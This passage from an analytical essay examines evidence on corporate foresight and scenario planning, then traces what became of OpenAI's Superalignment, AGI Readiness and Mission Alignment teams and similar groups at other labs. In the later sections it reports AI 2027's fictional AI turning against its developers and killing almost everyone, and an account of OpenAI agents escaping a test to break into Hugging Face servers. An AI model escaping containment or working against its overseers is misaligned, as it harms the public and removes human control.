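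They also checked which firms had changed position within their industry. Of the 20 vigilant firms, eight (40%) moved up, 11 (55%) stayed where they were and one (5%) moved down. Only 9% of the other firms moved up.

### The 33% and the 200%

In Rohrbeck and Kum's study, vigilant firms averaged 16% profitability, against 12% for all firms. The study measured profitability as earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, presumably as a share of sales. Rohrbeck and Kum describe the vigilant firms as 33% more profitable, because the difference of four percentage points is a third of 12. The 12% includes the vigilant firms, so this comparison understates their lead over the other groups, which averaged 9% or 10%.

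The second figure, 200%, is much easier to misread. The market value of vigilant firms grew by 75% on average and that of all firms by 25%. The difference is 50 percentage points, which is 200% of 25. If two companies were each worth €100 million in 2008 and grew at these rates, the first would have been worth €175 million in 2015, 40% more than the second at €125 million. Futures Platform says that companies can achieve "200% higher market capitalisation", which would make the first company worth €375 million.

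The growth figures are also hard to reconcile. If 36% of the 42 listed firms had been vigilant, as in the full survey, their 75% growth would have added 27 points to the overall average, more than the 25% reported for all the firms. The other firms would then have had to lose value on average, but the vulnerable ones gained 38%.

The most likely explanation is that fewer of the listed firms were vigilant. If a quarter of the 42 were vulnerable, for example, only about ten could have been vigilant. In a group of ten, one company whose value had risen sixfold would add 50 percentage points to the average. One or two very successful firms could therefore account for much of the 200% figure. Rohrbeck and Kum do not report a median, which would have reduced this problem.

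### Other explanations for the results

Profitable companies might be able to afford more foresight. Rohrbeck and Kum anticipated this objection and also compared preparedness with performance in 2008, when outperformers were, on average, less well prepared than underperformers. This answers the objection well, because it suggests that early success had not paid for the foresight. But it seems inconsistent with the 2013 survey, in which the best performers thought most highly of foresight. Successful firms may praise foresight without doing much of it, or the two studies may have defined success differently.

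But the 2008 comparison weakens another of their tests. If the vigilant firms started lower in their industries than the less prepared firms, they had more room to move up and less room to fall, and some would probably have recovered from a bad year anyway. This could explain part of the difference between 40% and 9%. It does not explain why so many vigilant firms reached the top group, since firms that recover from a bad year usually return to the middle.

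Good management in general is a more serious alternative explanation. A firm's foresight score was higher if respondents agreed that the firm shared information freely and often challenged its basic assumptions. A company could do both without a foresight unit, and both could increase its profits. The study reports no separate result for foresight units. Rohrbeck and Kum's sample was too small to account for research spending, past performance, investment and ownership, and they recommend that later researchers use larger samples and include these factors.

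A firm could be vigilant without doing much foresight. Only 29% of the 83 firms, or about 24, reached maturity level 3 or 4. About 30 were vigilant, so at least six of these had low or moderate maturity and counted as vigilant only because they needed little foresight. Such a firm might have done well in later years because its industry was stable.

The timing could have made this worse. The survey took place in autumn 2008, during the financial crisis, and two of the questions about need covered how strongly financial markets and the world economy affected the firm. A bank would naturally have given high answers, and so would have needed very mature foresight to count as vigilant. If its shares then did badly for years, the study would link this to poor preparation, even if the crisis had caused both the high need score and the poor returns.

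Rohrbeck and Kum address the concern about industries by adjusting for each firm's need for foresight and by defining outperformers and underperformers within each industry. The second adjustment is useful, but it does not apply to the 33% figure, which compares simple averages. Suppose telephone companies typically earn 30% by this measure and retailers 6%. Replacing three retailers with three telephone companies in a group of 20 would raise the group's average by 3.6 points, almost the entire 4-point difference between 16% and 12%.

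The missing firms could also have affected the results. Rohrbeck and Kum do not explain why they could not find profit figures for 13 of the 83. The number of vigilant firms fell from about 30 in the survey to 20 in the comparison of positions, so up to ten are missing from that test. If several of them had gone bankrupt, the remaining vigilant firms would look better than the original group, but if competitors had bought them at high prices, the comparison would leave out some successes.

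All the foresight data came from managers describing their own companies, and some of them worked in foresight. The researchers telephoned firms to find a suitable person and offered each participant a report comparing their firm's practices with those of others. This gave respondents a reason to answer carefully, but it was not an independent check. The profit and market figures came from a commercial database, so a manager who exaggerated the firm's foresight could not also have exaggerated its profits.

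Rohrbeck and Kum then looked for evidence of how foresight had helped or hurt particular firms, but they chose only firms that fitted their theory. The successful ones included carmakers with scouting teams and a food company that had studied customers' tastes. The failures included a maker of cash machines that had been slow to offer related services. They did not examine the vigilant firm that had moved down or the poorly prepared firms that had moved up, which would have been a better test of whether foresight was responsible.

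The researchers also had a professional interest in the result. Kum was a manager at the consultancy Deloitte, and Rohrbeck mentioned more than 30 "implementation projects" in his 2018 slides. The consultancy Rohrbeck Heger uses a version of the same maturity model to assess clients. Deutsche Telekom's laboratories helped run the original survey, and Rohrbeck, Mahdjour and colleagues (2009) published its first results. But Rohrbeck and Kum also published findings that would not help a consultant sell more foresight, above all that the neurotic firms, which did more foresight than they needed, lost market value.

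Rohrbeck made broader claims when he presented the study to the public. Aarhus BSS's *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, an article from his university, reports him as saying that the results also applied to Danish companies of all sizes. But the survey had excluded small companies, and the 2018 paper notes that they usually practise foresight informally.

Firms whose managers described suitable foresight practices in 2008 tended to outperform their competitors in 2015, and the earlier performance figures make it unlikely that initial wealth was the reason. Foresight may have contributed, but so may good management, a stable industry or luck. The 33% and 200% figures are not reliable estimates of what a company would gain by setting up a foresight unit.

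### Earlier and later studies

In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and had higher profitability and returns on capital. Phadnis (2017) points out that their design could not rule out that stronger firms were more likely to use scenarios. Rohrbeck and Kum's later study dealt with this problem better because it measured foresight seven years before the results.

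Most of the later support comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Schwarz, Rohrbeck and Wach (2020), in *Corporate foresight as a microfoundation of dynamic capabilities*, found that both a company's foresight practices and the training of its leaders were associated with better results. They attribute this to leaders' ability to question the current business, decide under uncertainty and move resources. If they are right, a company might gain as much from training the executives who make decisions as from hiring people to advise them.

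Rohrbeck's slides include a study of individual innovation projects, which relates more directly to what companies build. Teams that looked further ahead produced more innovative work, especially when they had money to spare. Very detailed planning weakened the benefit, but planning so little that a team had almost no structure was also harmful.

However, at least one study, *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* (2019), found no significant change in how participants at four organisations rated their organisation's agility after scenario planning. This casts doubt on the idea that a workshop quickly makes a company more adaptable, but the study was small and measured opinions, so it does not contradict the findings about profit.

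Comparing companies that use foresight with those that don't is also becoming harder, because so many now use it. Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt's *Use of strategic foresight in market decisions* puts the share of large companies using such methods at over 90%. The few that use none are likely to be unusual in other ways. Researchers will learn more by comparing companies that give foresight staff different amounts of money or authority. The maturity score barely measures these differences. A firm scores higher for linking foresight to research and strategy, but not for letting foresight staff approve or block a project.

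No independent team appears to have repeated the seven-year comparison. Rohrbeck's group surveyed 200 companies for its 2018 study and classed only a quarter as vigilant. All Things Innovation's *Institutionalizing Strategic Foresight* (2025) lists a further survey of more than 300 companies in 2023. The companies in the 2018 study have now reported seven more years of results. A new comparison could include the firms that disappeared, adjust profits for industry and account for how well each company was doing at the start.

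## Experiments on whether scenarios change decisions

Researchers can test whether scenarios change decisions by randomly assigning some people to use them and others to work without them. The second group shows roughly what the first would have done, on average, without scenarios. This comes closer to showing the effect of foresight than comparing companies, which cannot show what any of them would have decided without it. However, most of the decisions in these experiments are small or imaginary. Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, went through more than 3,700 search results and found only 16 suitable publications, the latest from 2016. About half of the studies in them used students.

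### Freight experts and the year 2037

The most realistic test took place in the American freight industry. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. Executives, government planners and consultants judged possible investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The agencies intended to use the answers in their own planning.

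Before the workshop, each expert said which investments the agency should make and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one scenario, with a 12-page brochure and a fictional newscast dated 2 November 2037. People with the same scenario spent the morning discussing it, then divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed between one and three. In the afternoon the groups compared their results. The experts answered the original questions again after the morning session, and once more after seeing all the scenarios.

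These experts were about as confident at the end of the day as at the start, although advocates often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. In the state workshop, they expressed the highest level of confidence in 158 of 343 recommendations beforehand and 157 afterwards. Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) report in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* that individual answers did change, with 51 recommendations dropping from the highest level and 50 rising to it. For instance, five experts became less sure about investing in cargo airports in western Washington, while six became convinced about waterways on the Columbia and Snake rivers. At the port, average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after.

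The experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55% of cases in the state workshop and 69% at the port. These figures probably overstate the scenarios' effect. People often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, and the port's questionnaire recorded smaller changes because it had seven levels of confidence instead of four. Phadnis and colleagues had no control group to show how many answers would have changed anyway, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice.

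The scenario's content made some difference. After the morning session at the port, 63% of the changed judgements about investments that suited the scenario had become more favourable, compared with 47% for all investments. Of the changed judgements about investments that looked wasteful in the scenario, 69% had become less favourable, compared with 53% overall. But the researchers classified investments as useful or wasteful from votes that the same experts had cast only a few minutes earlier, so it is hardly surprising that the experts' judgements tended to match their votes.

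In the state workshop, recommendations to invest fell from 274 to 249 of the 343, or from 80% to 73%, and recommendations against rose from 69 to 94. Phadnis and colleagues did not test this change. Scenarios may make people a little more willing to recommend against investing, although a day of hearing other experts' objections could have had the same effect.

At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of funding 13 kinds of infrastructure. They chose the least flexible option, paying for specific projects immediately, 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% of the time afterwards. Support for giving money to a region without yet choosing the projects rose from 12% to 23%. In their later advice to managers, Schoemaker and Phadnis write that the scenarios led these experts towards flexible approaches. That is true of the change but could mislead readers, because the least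 flexible option remained by far the most popular.

### Wider ranges and greater confidence

Earlier experiments on confidence had contradicted each other. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments on the ranges people give around their estimates. For example, a manager might be 90% sure that next year's market share will be between 18% and 22%. If the true figures fall outside such ranges half the time, the manager is overconfident and should widen them. Schoemaker's subjects, MBA students, chose issues that mattered to them, such as a profit margin, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios.

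The effect could reverse when students had to explain how extreme outcomes might come about. Schoemaker says in a note to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* that their ranges could then shrink because they did not believe their own explanations. This is a problem for planners, who write extreme scenarios so that managers will take them seriously. Wack's team had deliberately used a similar disbelief in 1972, when it showed Shell's managers how many miracles their preferred future required.

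Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek gave psychology undergraduates a 45-minute session with scenarios about topics such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. But according to Crawford, those who read two opposing scenarios also gave wider ranges. A person can therefore feel surer of a best guess while accepting that the answer could be further from it, so researchers need to measure both confidence and the width of the range to see both effects.

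Neither measure shows whether the forecasts were accurate. Schnaars and Topol tested this in 1987 with students and corporate planners. Those who used several scenarios forecast no more accurately than those who used none, and were just as surprised when they learned of their errors.

### Choosing a strategy

The results are more encouraging for choices than for forecasts. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), participants used a computer tool to recommend a way of managing a fishery. The tool presented the uncertainty as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose robust strategies, which performed well across the whole range of possible conditions. Forecasts are a realistic comparison, since a firm without scenario planners would probably use them. The result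 fits the move towards flexible funding at the federal agency.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, the tendency to judge the same facts differently depending on the wording. A manager might approve a project when told it has a 70% chance of success but reject it when told it has a 30% chance of failure. In their experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias, and it improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated their own decisions, and they may have given higher ratings simply because they had worked harder.

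Meissner and Wulf also tried a shortened version of the scenario process. As Crawford reads the results, it may have reduced framing bias no more than doing no planning. If so, an executive who reads only the finished scenarios could miss most of the benefit. That would help explain why so few executives told the Nuremberg Institute that their company's reports were useful.

The experiment in *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) came closest to reproducing the problem Kodak and Nokia faced. Participants played a business game over several rounds, during which a successful strategy stopped working. Those who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the one that won. Imagining these futures helped less if a player had been very successful with the old strategy.

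This fits the freight study, where experts who had been certain of a judgement beforehand changed it only 36% of the time after using one scenario, compared with an average of 71% at the port. Part of the gap comes from the scale, because someone who is already certain can't become more certain. Still, both studies suggest that scenarios have the least effect on the people a foresight unit most needs to persuade. The game also made switching easier than it is in business, since the old strategy had visibly failed, whereas Kodak's film sales kept growing for almost twenty years after its planners' warning.

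In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) studied whether scenario planning changed how employees at four companies made decisions in general. The employees described their decisions as more intuitive afterwards. It is unclear whether a company should want this. Chermack, who wrote a guide to the method, also co-authored all six quasi-experiments (studies without random assignment) in Crawford's review. Three of the six had no comparison group.

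### When the probabilities add up to too much

A scenario has to be detailed enough for managers to imagine, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true. An oil embargo caused by a war cannot be more probable than an oil embargo from any cause, yet people often judge it to be, because the war explains how the embargo could happen. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Schoemaker found it among his students and suggested that scenarios work by using this bias to counteract overconfidence.

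Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing the forecasts of political experts, showed that scenarios can lead people to overestimate the chances of the outcomes they imagine. In two of his workshops, as Crawford recounts, professionals gave higher probabilities to extreme changes in a country's fortunes after working through scenarios. The increase was larger among specialists than among people judging outside their field. In another study, participants considered how history might have turned out differently. They gave the alternatives more total probability when they split them into separate stories than when they judged them as a group.

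Suppose a firm is deciding whether to build a battery factory, and its planners write four scenarios that together cover every possible level of demand. A director reads them one at a time and notes how likely each seems.

| Demand for batteries | Director's estimate | Scaled to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | 40% | 31% |
| Steady growth | 35% | 27% |
| Stagnation | 30% | 23% |
| Collapse | 25% | 19% |
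| Total | 130% | 100% |

Only one of the four scenarios can happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%. If the factory would make €50 million in a boom and lose €25 million otherwise, the director's 40% estimate for a boom gives an average profit of €5 million. Scaling all the estimates down equally lowers the 40% to 31%, which gives an average loss of about €2 million, so the director would approve a factory that should be rejected. This correction is rough, since the director may have found one story much more gripping than the others.

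The same mistake could lead a board to cancel a good project after reading a vivid story about disaster. Crawford describes an experiment by Sedor in which people forecast higher earnings after reading a scenario about a company's plans to increase them, especially if the company had been losing money. In Crawford's own experiments, which varied how threatening a short business description was, even small changes in the information biased how people then thought about the future. Whoever writes the scenarios can therefore influence the decision, even without meaning to.

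How much harm this does depends on people's initial estimates. A board that gives a price collapse a 1% chance when the real chance is 10% would benefit from a story that makes the collapse easier to imagine. But scenarios could have little effect on managers with the firmest views, even while swaying more open-minded ones too much. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that events it explained had nearly turned out differently.

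In a forecasting tournament described by Collins in *Better forecasting*, some participants learned to develop scenarios and others learned to reason about probability. The scenario lessons included checking that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins considers it a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement. Shell's planners left probabilities out of their scenarios, but its managers still had to decide how much weight to give each one.

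### From a workshop to a board

The freight experts gave their final answers within a week of the workshop and did not have to defend them afterwards. Nobody measured whether they held the same views a year later, or whether the agencies built anything different. A foresight unit has to keep making its case through several budgets, while the people it persuades change jobs and the executives whose projects it threatens argue back. In one of Crawford's three interviews with people who had taken part in scenario planning, an engineer at a clean energy firm praised the workshops but added that "the CEO and Board of Directors call the shots".

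A workshop can, however, show that scenarios are able to change decisions. If they had changed nobody's choices in these workshops, there would be little reason to believe the larger claims made for Shell. The experiments make it plausible that Shell's managers delayed some refineries or preferred to build in stages. They offer less support for Wack's hope that scenarios would change a manager's whole picture of the world. In a study by Bradfield, students resisted when the organisers urged them to consider more extreme futures, and drew most of their ideas from recent news.

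The experiments and the company interviews seem to differ on whether foresight stops projects. Rohrbeck and Gemünden heard far more about foresight being used to start projects than to oppose them, but opposition to new spending rose in the state freight workshop. The workshop's format may explain the difference. Every freight expert had to veto at least one investment, and could do so without offending a boss or colleague. In most companies, a planner who wants to veto a project has to raise the objection unprompted and usually has no vote on it.

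Organisations also differ in how ready they are to listen. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful workshop with a failed one and concludes that interviews beforehand can help predict whether a workshop will succeed. The warning signs include managers who defend a failing strategy, put off a difficult choice or leave it to somebody else. An experiment with volunteers or invited experts will include few such people, so it probably overstates what the same workshop would achieve in a troubled company.

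Schoemaker and Phadnis describe one case with a longer follow-up, in which the chemical producer Alchemy tested its supply chain plans for Asia against four scenarios around 2011. By mid-2014, projects that suited most of the scenarios were going ahead smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. We would expect this from the fishery and freight experiments, but Alchemy had no control group. China's economy had also slowed in the meantime, which could alone have led the company to suspend some of the projects.

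They also describe a large American transport company where senior managers held lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but then hesitated to present their scenarios to top executives. "We are trained to argue our case with evidence and data," said one engineer, who worried that the scenarios would sound like fiction.

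## What became of the futures and mission teams at AI companies

OpenAI's staff had less reason than the transport company's engineers to fear that top executives would dismiss their warnings. In July 2023 OpenAI's leaders warned in *Introducing Superalignment* that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. A team that studied the long-term future there did not have to persuade its employer that the subject mattered, but like the planners at Shell and Xerox, it had no authority over what the company released. Between May 2024 and February 2026 OpenAI closed three such teams, and its first chief futurist left a few months later.

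### Superalignment and the promised 20%

OpenAI's Superalignment was a research team rather than a foresight unit, but its purpose came from a forecast. Companies were training AI models to behave well partly by having people rate their answers. OpenAI expected this to fail once a model was too clever for people to judge its work. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human researcher at alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions, and to have it do most of the research. The team also planned to test its methods by deliberately training badly behaved models and checking whether the methods could detect them.

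Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led its Superalignment team with Jan Leike. The team had about 25 members left when OpenAI closed it in May 2024 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

OpenAI had promised that over four years it would give the problem 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Compute is the chip capacity needed to train and run AI. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to this share, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% in each of four years, or very little until the fourth year.

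The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker investigation in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. Whether this broke the promise depends on whether the promise meant 20% every year or 5% a year. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the promise and an average of 200 over the following year, a 2% share would be 4 units. That is a fifth of the 20 units due under the first reading, but close to the 5 units due under the second.

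The people involved seem to have read the promise less generously. According to the New Yorker, Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. A researcher said most of the team's compute was on the company's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI kept better hardware for profitable work, but OpenAI disputes this.

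The Superalignment team also lost its sponsor, Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never went back to work. Kahn's sources thought he was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Five of them said the compute shortage got worse after he left, though another said it had existed from the start. At IBM, John Thompson had refused to run the venture programme unless he controlled some of the money. Superalignment had been promised much more, but had to ask for its compute every quarter.

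The Superalignment team produced research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Its closest link to a product was CriticGPT, a model that finds mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI announced CriticGPT about six weeks after the team closed and said it was starting to use such models to help the people who rate answers during training. Leike co-wrote the CriticGPT paper, and using AI to help people evaluate AI was the first step in Superalignment's plan. OpenAI might have developed such a tool anyway, since it needed accurate ratings for its existing products.

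OpenAI explained the closure by saying that alignment researchers would do better inside its main research department than apart from it. Holmes took this argument seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but accepted that critics had good reason for doubt. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added that they wanted to focus more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Millett's study of business scenarios gives OpenAI's argument some support, since he found that scenarios influenced decisions when the people who wrote them also carried out the conclusions. But a researcher in a large department has to compete for chips with projects that will produce results sooner. When he left, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

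Altman has since given a more personal reason for safety researchers' departures, telling the New Yorker that his "vibes" did not suit much of the traditional work on AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Tech Brew reports that when the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." OpenAI still employed people on closely related problems, so the representative may not have known about them.

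### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage's team at OpenAI studied whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person. He advised the executives and the board. When he resigned in October 2024, OpenAI moved his staff to other teams. The size of his team is unclear.

Brundage concluded that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* records that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. The executives apparently agreed with the team's unwelcome finding, but the company carried on. Brundage distinguished being ready in 2024 from being on track to be ready in time, so an executive could accept that OpenAI was not yet ready and still expect the gaps to close.

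In his farewell post, he wrote that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He did not accuse OpenAI of ignoring him, and wrote that he had already told the executives and the board what he thought was missing. Some of the team's projects would move to a new group, Mission Alignment, and the team's economists would work under OpenAI's new chief economist.

Brundage credited the teams he had led over the years with OpenAI's first system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, and with its programme of inviting outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour before a launch. OpenAI was still publishing system cards in 2026. They are the longest-lasting policy anyone has traced to the company's long-term advisers, though most of the work was done before the team was called AGI Readiness. A system card mainly informs outsiders about a model. It can affect the model itself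 only if the company finds a problem while preparing the report and has time to fix it.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024. Before joining, he had published a year-by-year story of how AI might develop up to 2026. He told the news site Vox that he left because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Kokotajlo later estimated nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left.

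In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By late 2027 its staff can no longer follow what their systems are doing, and they find evidence that the newest one is working against them. In one ending, the company keeps going because a Chinese rival is close behind, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and returns to a system that people can monitor.

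The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same technical forecast and diverge only when the company makes a choice. Shell's planners would have wanted scenarios that differed much earlier. Branching at a choice is closer to Herman Kahn's original method at RAND of asking at each step what somebody could do to prevent the outcome.

The American vice-president, JD Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027". There is no public evidence that it changed a decision at OpenAI, or that Kokotajlo's forecasts did while he worked there. Any similar forecasts he wrote for executives would be in OpenAI's internal files.

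His departure also shows why complaints from OpenAI's former staff are an incomplete record. Kahn reports that until May 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company or even acknowledged the clause. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman said he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's shares, but some dissatisfied employees who left earlier may still have kept quiet because of it.

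### Mission Alignment and the chief futurist

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati announced she was leaving. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017, led the team and reported to Altman. By February 2026 OpenAI had closed the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

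Accounts of what the team did vary. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of work to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like engineering. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* describes a group that explained the company's mission to staff and the public and checked that internal operations were consistent with it. A team of seven could more easily have done the second job. It might have had considerable influence inside the company, but it is hard to trace the effect of, for example, a conversation that persuades a manager to word a policy differently.

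In October 2025, after OpenAI had subpoenaed non-profit groups that criticised it, Achiam wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He kept his job, which suggests that a senior adviser could criticise OpenAI publicly without immediate punishment. His decision to post may also mean that he had little success in private, since he would otherwise have had less reason to speak publicly.

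Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* reports that OpenAI called the Mission Alignment team's closure routine and said the members would do similar work in other groups, but did not specify which. That may be true, and closing a team does not prove that it had no effect, because its members can take their ideas with them, as about half of Intel's social researchers did when they joined product groups. But an outsider can no longer tell who is responsible for raising concerns about the mission, and the former members now have managers with other goals.

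Achiam became chief futurist, to study how AI would change the world. He planned to work with Jason Pruet, a physicist at OpenAI, but it was unclear whether he would have a team. According to techyes, he testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that he tried to think about AI's effects on society, the economy, and national and international security. He called the job "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI".

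Achiam held the post for about five months. Wired reported in July 2026 that he was leaving to work on safe AI outside the large laboratories and had told staff that no single incident prompted his departure. AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of the news, adds that OpenAI had not said whether it would replace him. Nobody has publicly connected a product or policy with his work as futurist, but five months was very little time. By comparison, Ted Newland had been thinking about the future for six years when Shell's team produced its first full set of scenarios.

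### Social-impact teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how people use the company's AI model, Claude, and how it affects them. At the end of 2025 the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000. In 2023 the team and a non-profit group, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it disclosed that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution, the written principles it uses in training. The change was small, but Anthropic named the research behind it, which Intel never did for a chip influenced by its futurist.

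The team also built Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into topics without showing analysts the individual chats. In 2024 Clio exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. The accounts' pattern of use broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did, and the company removed them.

Both decisions concerned how people already used AI or wanted it to behave. Anthropic's economists look further ahead, and regularly publish figures on what kinds of work people do with Claude. The figures help governments and other researchers, but it is harder to see which product Anthropic would change because of them. In March 2026 the company put the economists, the Societal Impacts team and the group that tests Claude for dangerous abilities into a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder, which gave them the kind of sponsor that Superalignment lost.

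DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set up a unit called Ethics & Society in 2017 to help engineers apply ethics and help society anticipate the effects of AI. Its outside advisers included the economist Diane Coyle and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2024 researchers at the laboratory and several universities published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, more than 250 pages on programs that act on a user's behalf. It came out before such assistants were in wide use, early enough to influence Google's. But its recommendations were for the whole industry, and if a Google engineer limited what an assistant could buy, the idea could just as easily have come from the security team.

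In early 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, advertised for an economist to lead a small team on the economy after AGI and report directly to him. The team's work would reach a senior person at the laboratory, but not someone who runs Google's products.

### The resignations and dismissals of 2026

Several other people who worked on safety and ethics left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, who stayed for less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports these departures alongside a change at the top of the sales organisation, so safety staff were not the only senior people leaving.

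David Robinson's resignation in October is more informative because he explained it at length. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, the kind of report that Brundage's teams had started. He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

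Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", fixing problems after they appeared. He argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

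Robinson's findings reached OpenAI's leadership, since the company published his reports with its major launches. He complained that it then moved on to the next launch too quickly to take enough care. This resembles Wack's experience in 1972, when Shell's managers appreciated his presentations but mostly did not act on them. But Robinson is only one witness, and OpenAI had shelved a model that week after it failed the company's own safety tests, so bad news evidently did change at least one decision.

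The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, which the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October, raises the different question of whether staff can deliver such news safely. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

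The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR and told him so only verbally. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. Balesni believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

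The safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a four-page letter on 8 October, addressed to the company's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors could see.

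*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not describe the violations. Achiam, who had left by then, said that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but he thought nobody could judge whether OpenAI's response was justified without knowing what kind of information was involved.

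He is right about that. The company could have given different reasons because the three people had broken different rules, or because it had decided to remove them and then looked for grounds. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes people for unwelcome findings. It is better evidence that staff might now expect punishment, because they do not know which conversations with METR were acceptable. Fear of this kind did a lot of harm at Nokia, where managers promised their superiors more than the software could deliver.

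## When risk planning changed AI releases

AI companies also have written rules meant to ensure that they act on a warning no matter who gives it. Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that require particular safeguards when an AI model has specified abilities. Shell's managers could admire a scenario without changing their plans, but a safety framework sets out in advance what executives should do if a forecast comes true.

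### From an imagined harm to a rule

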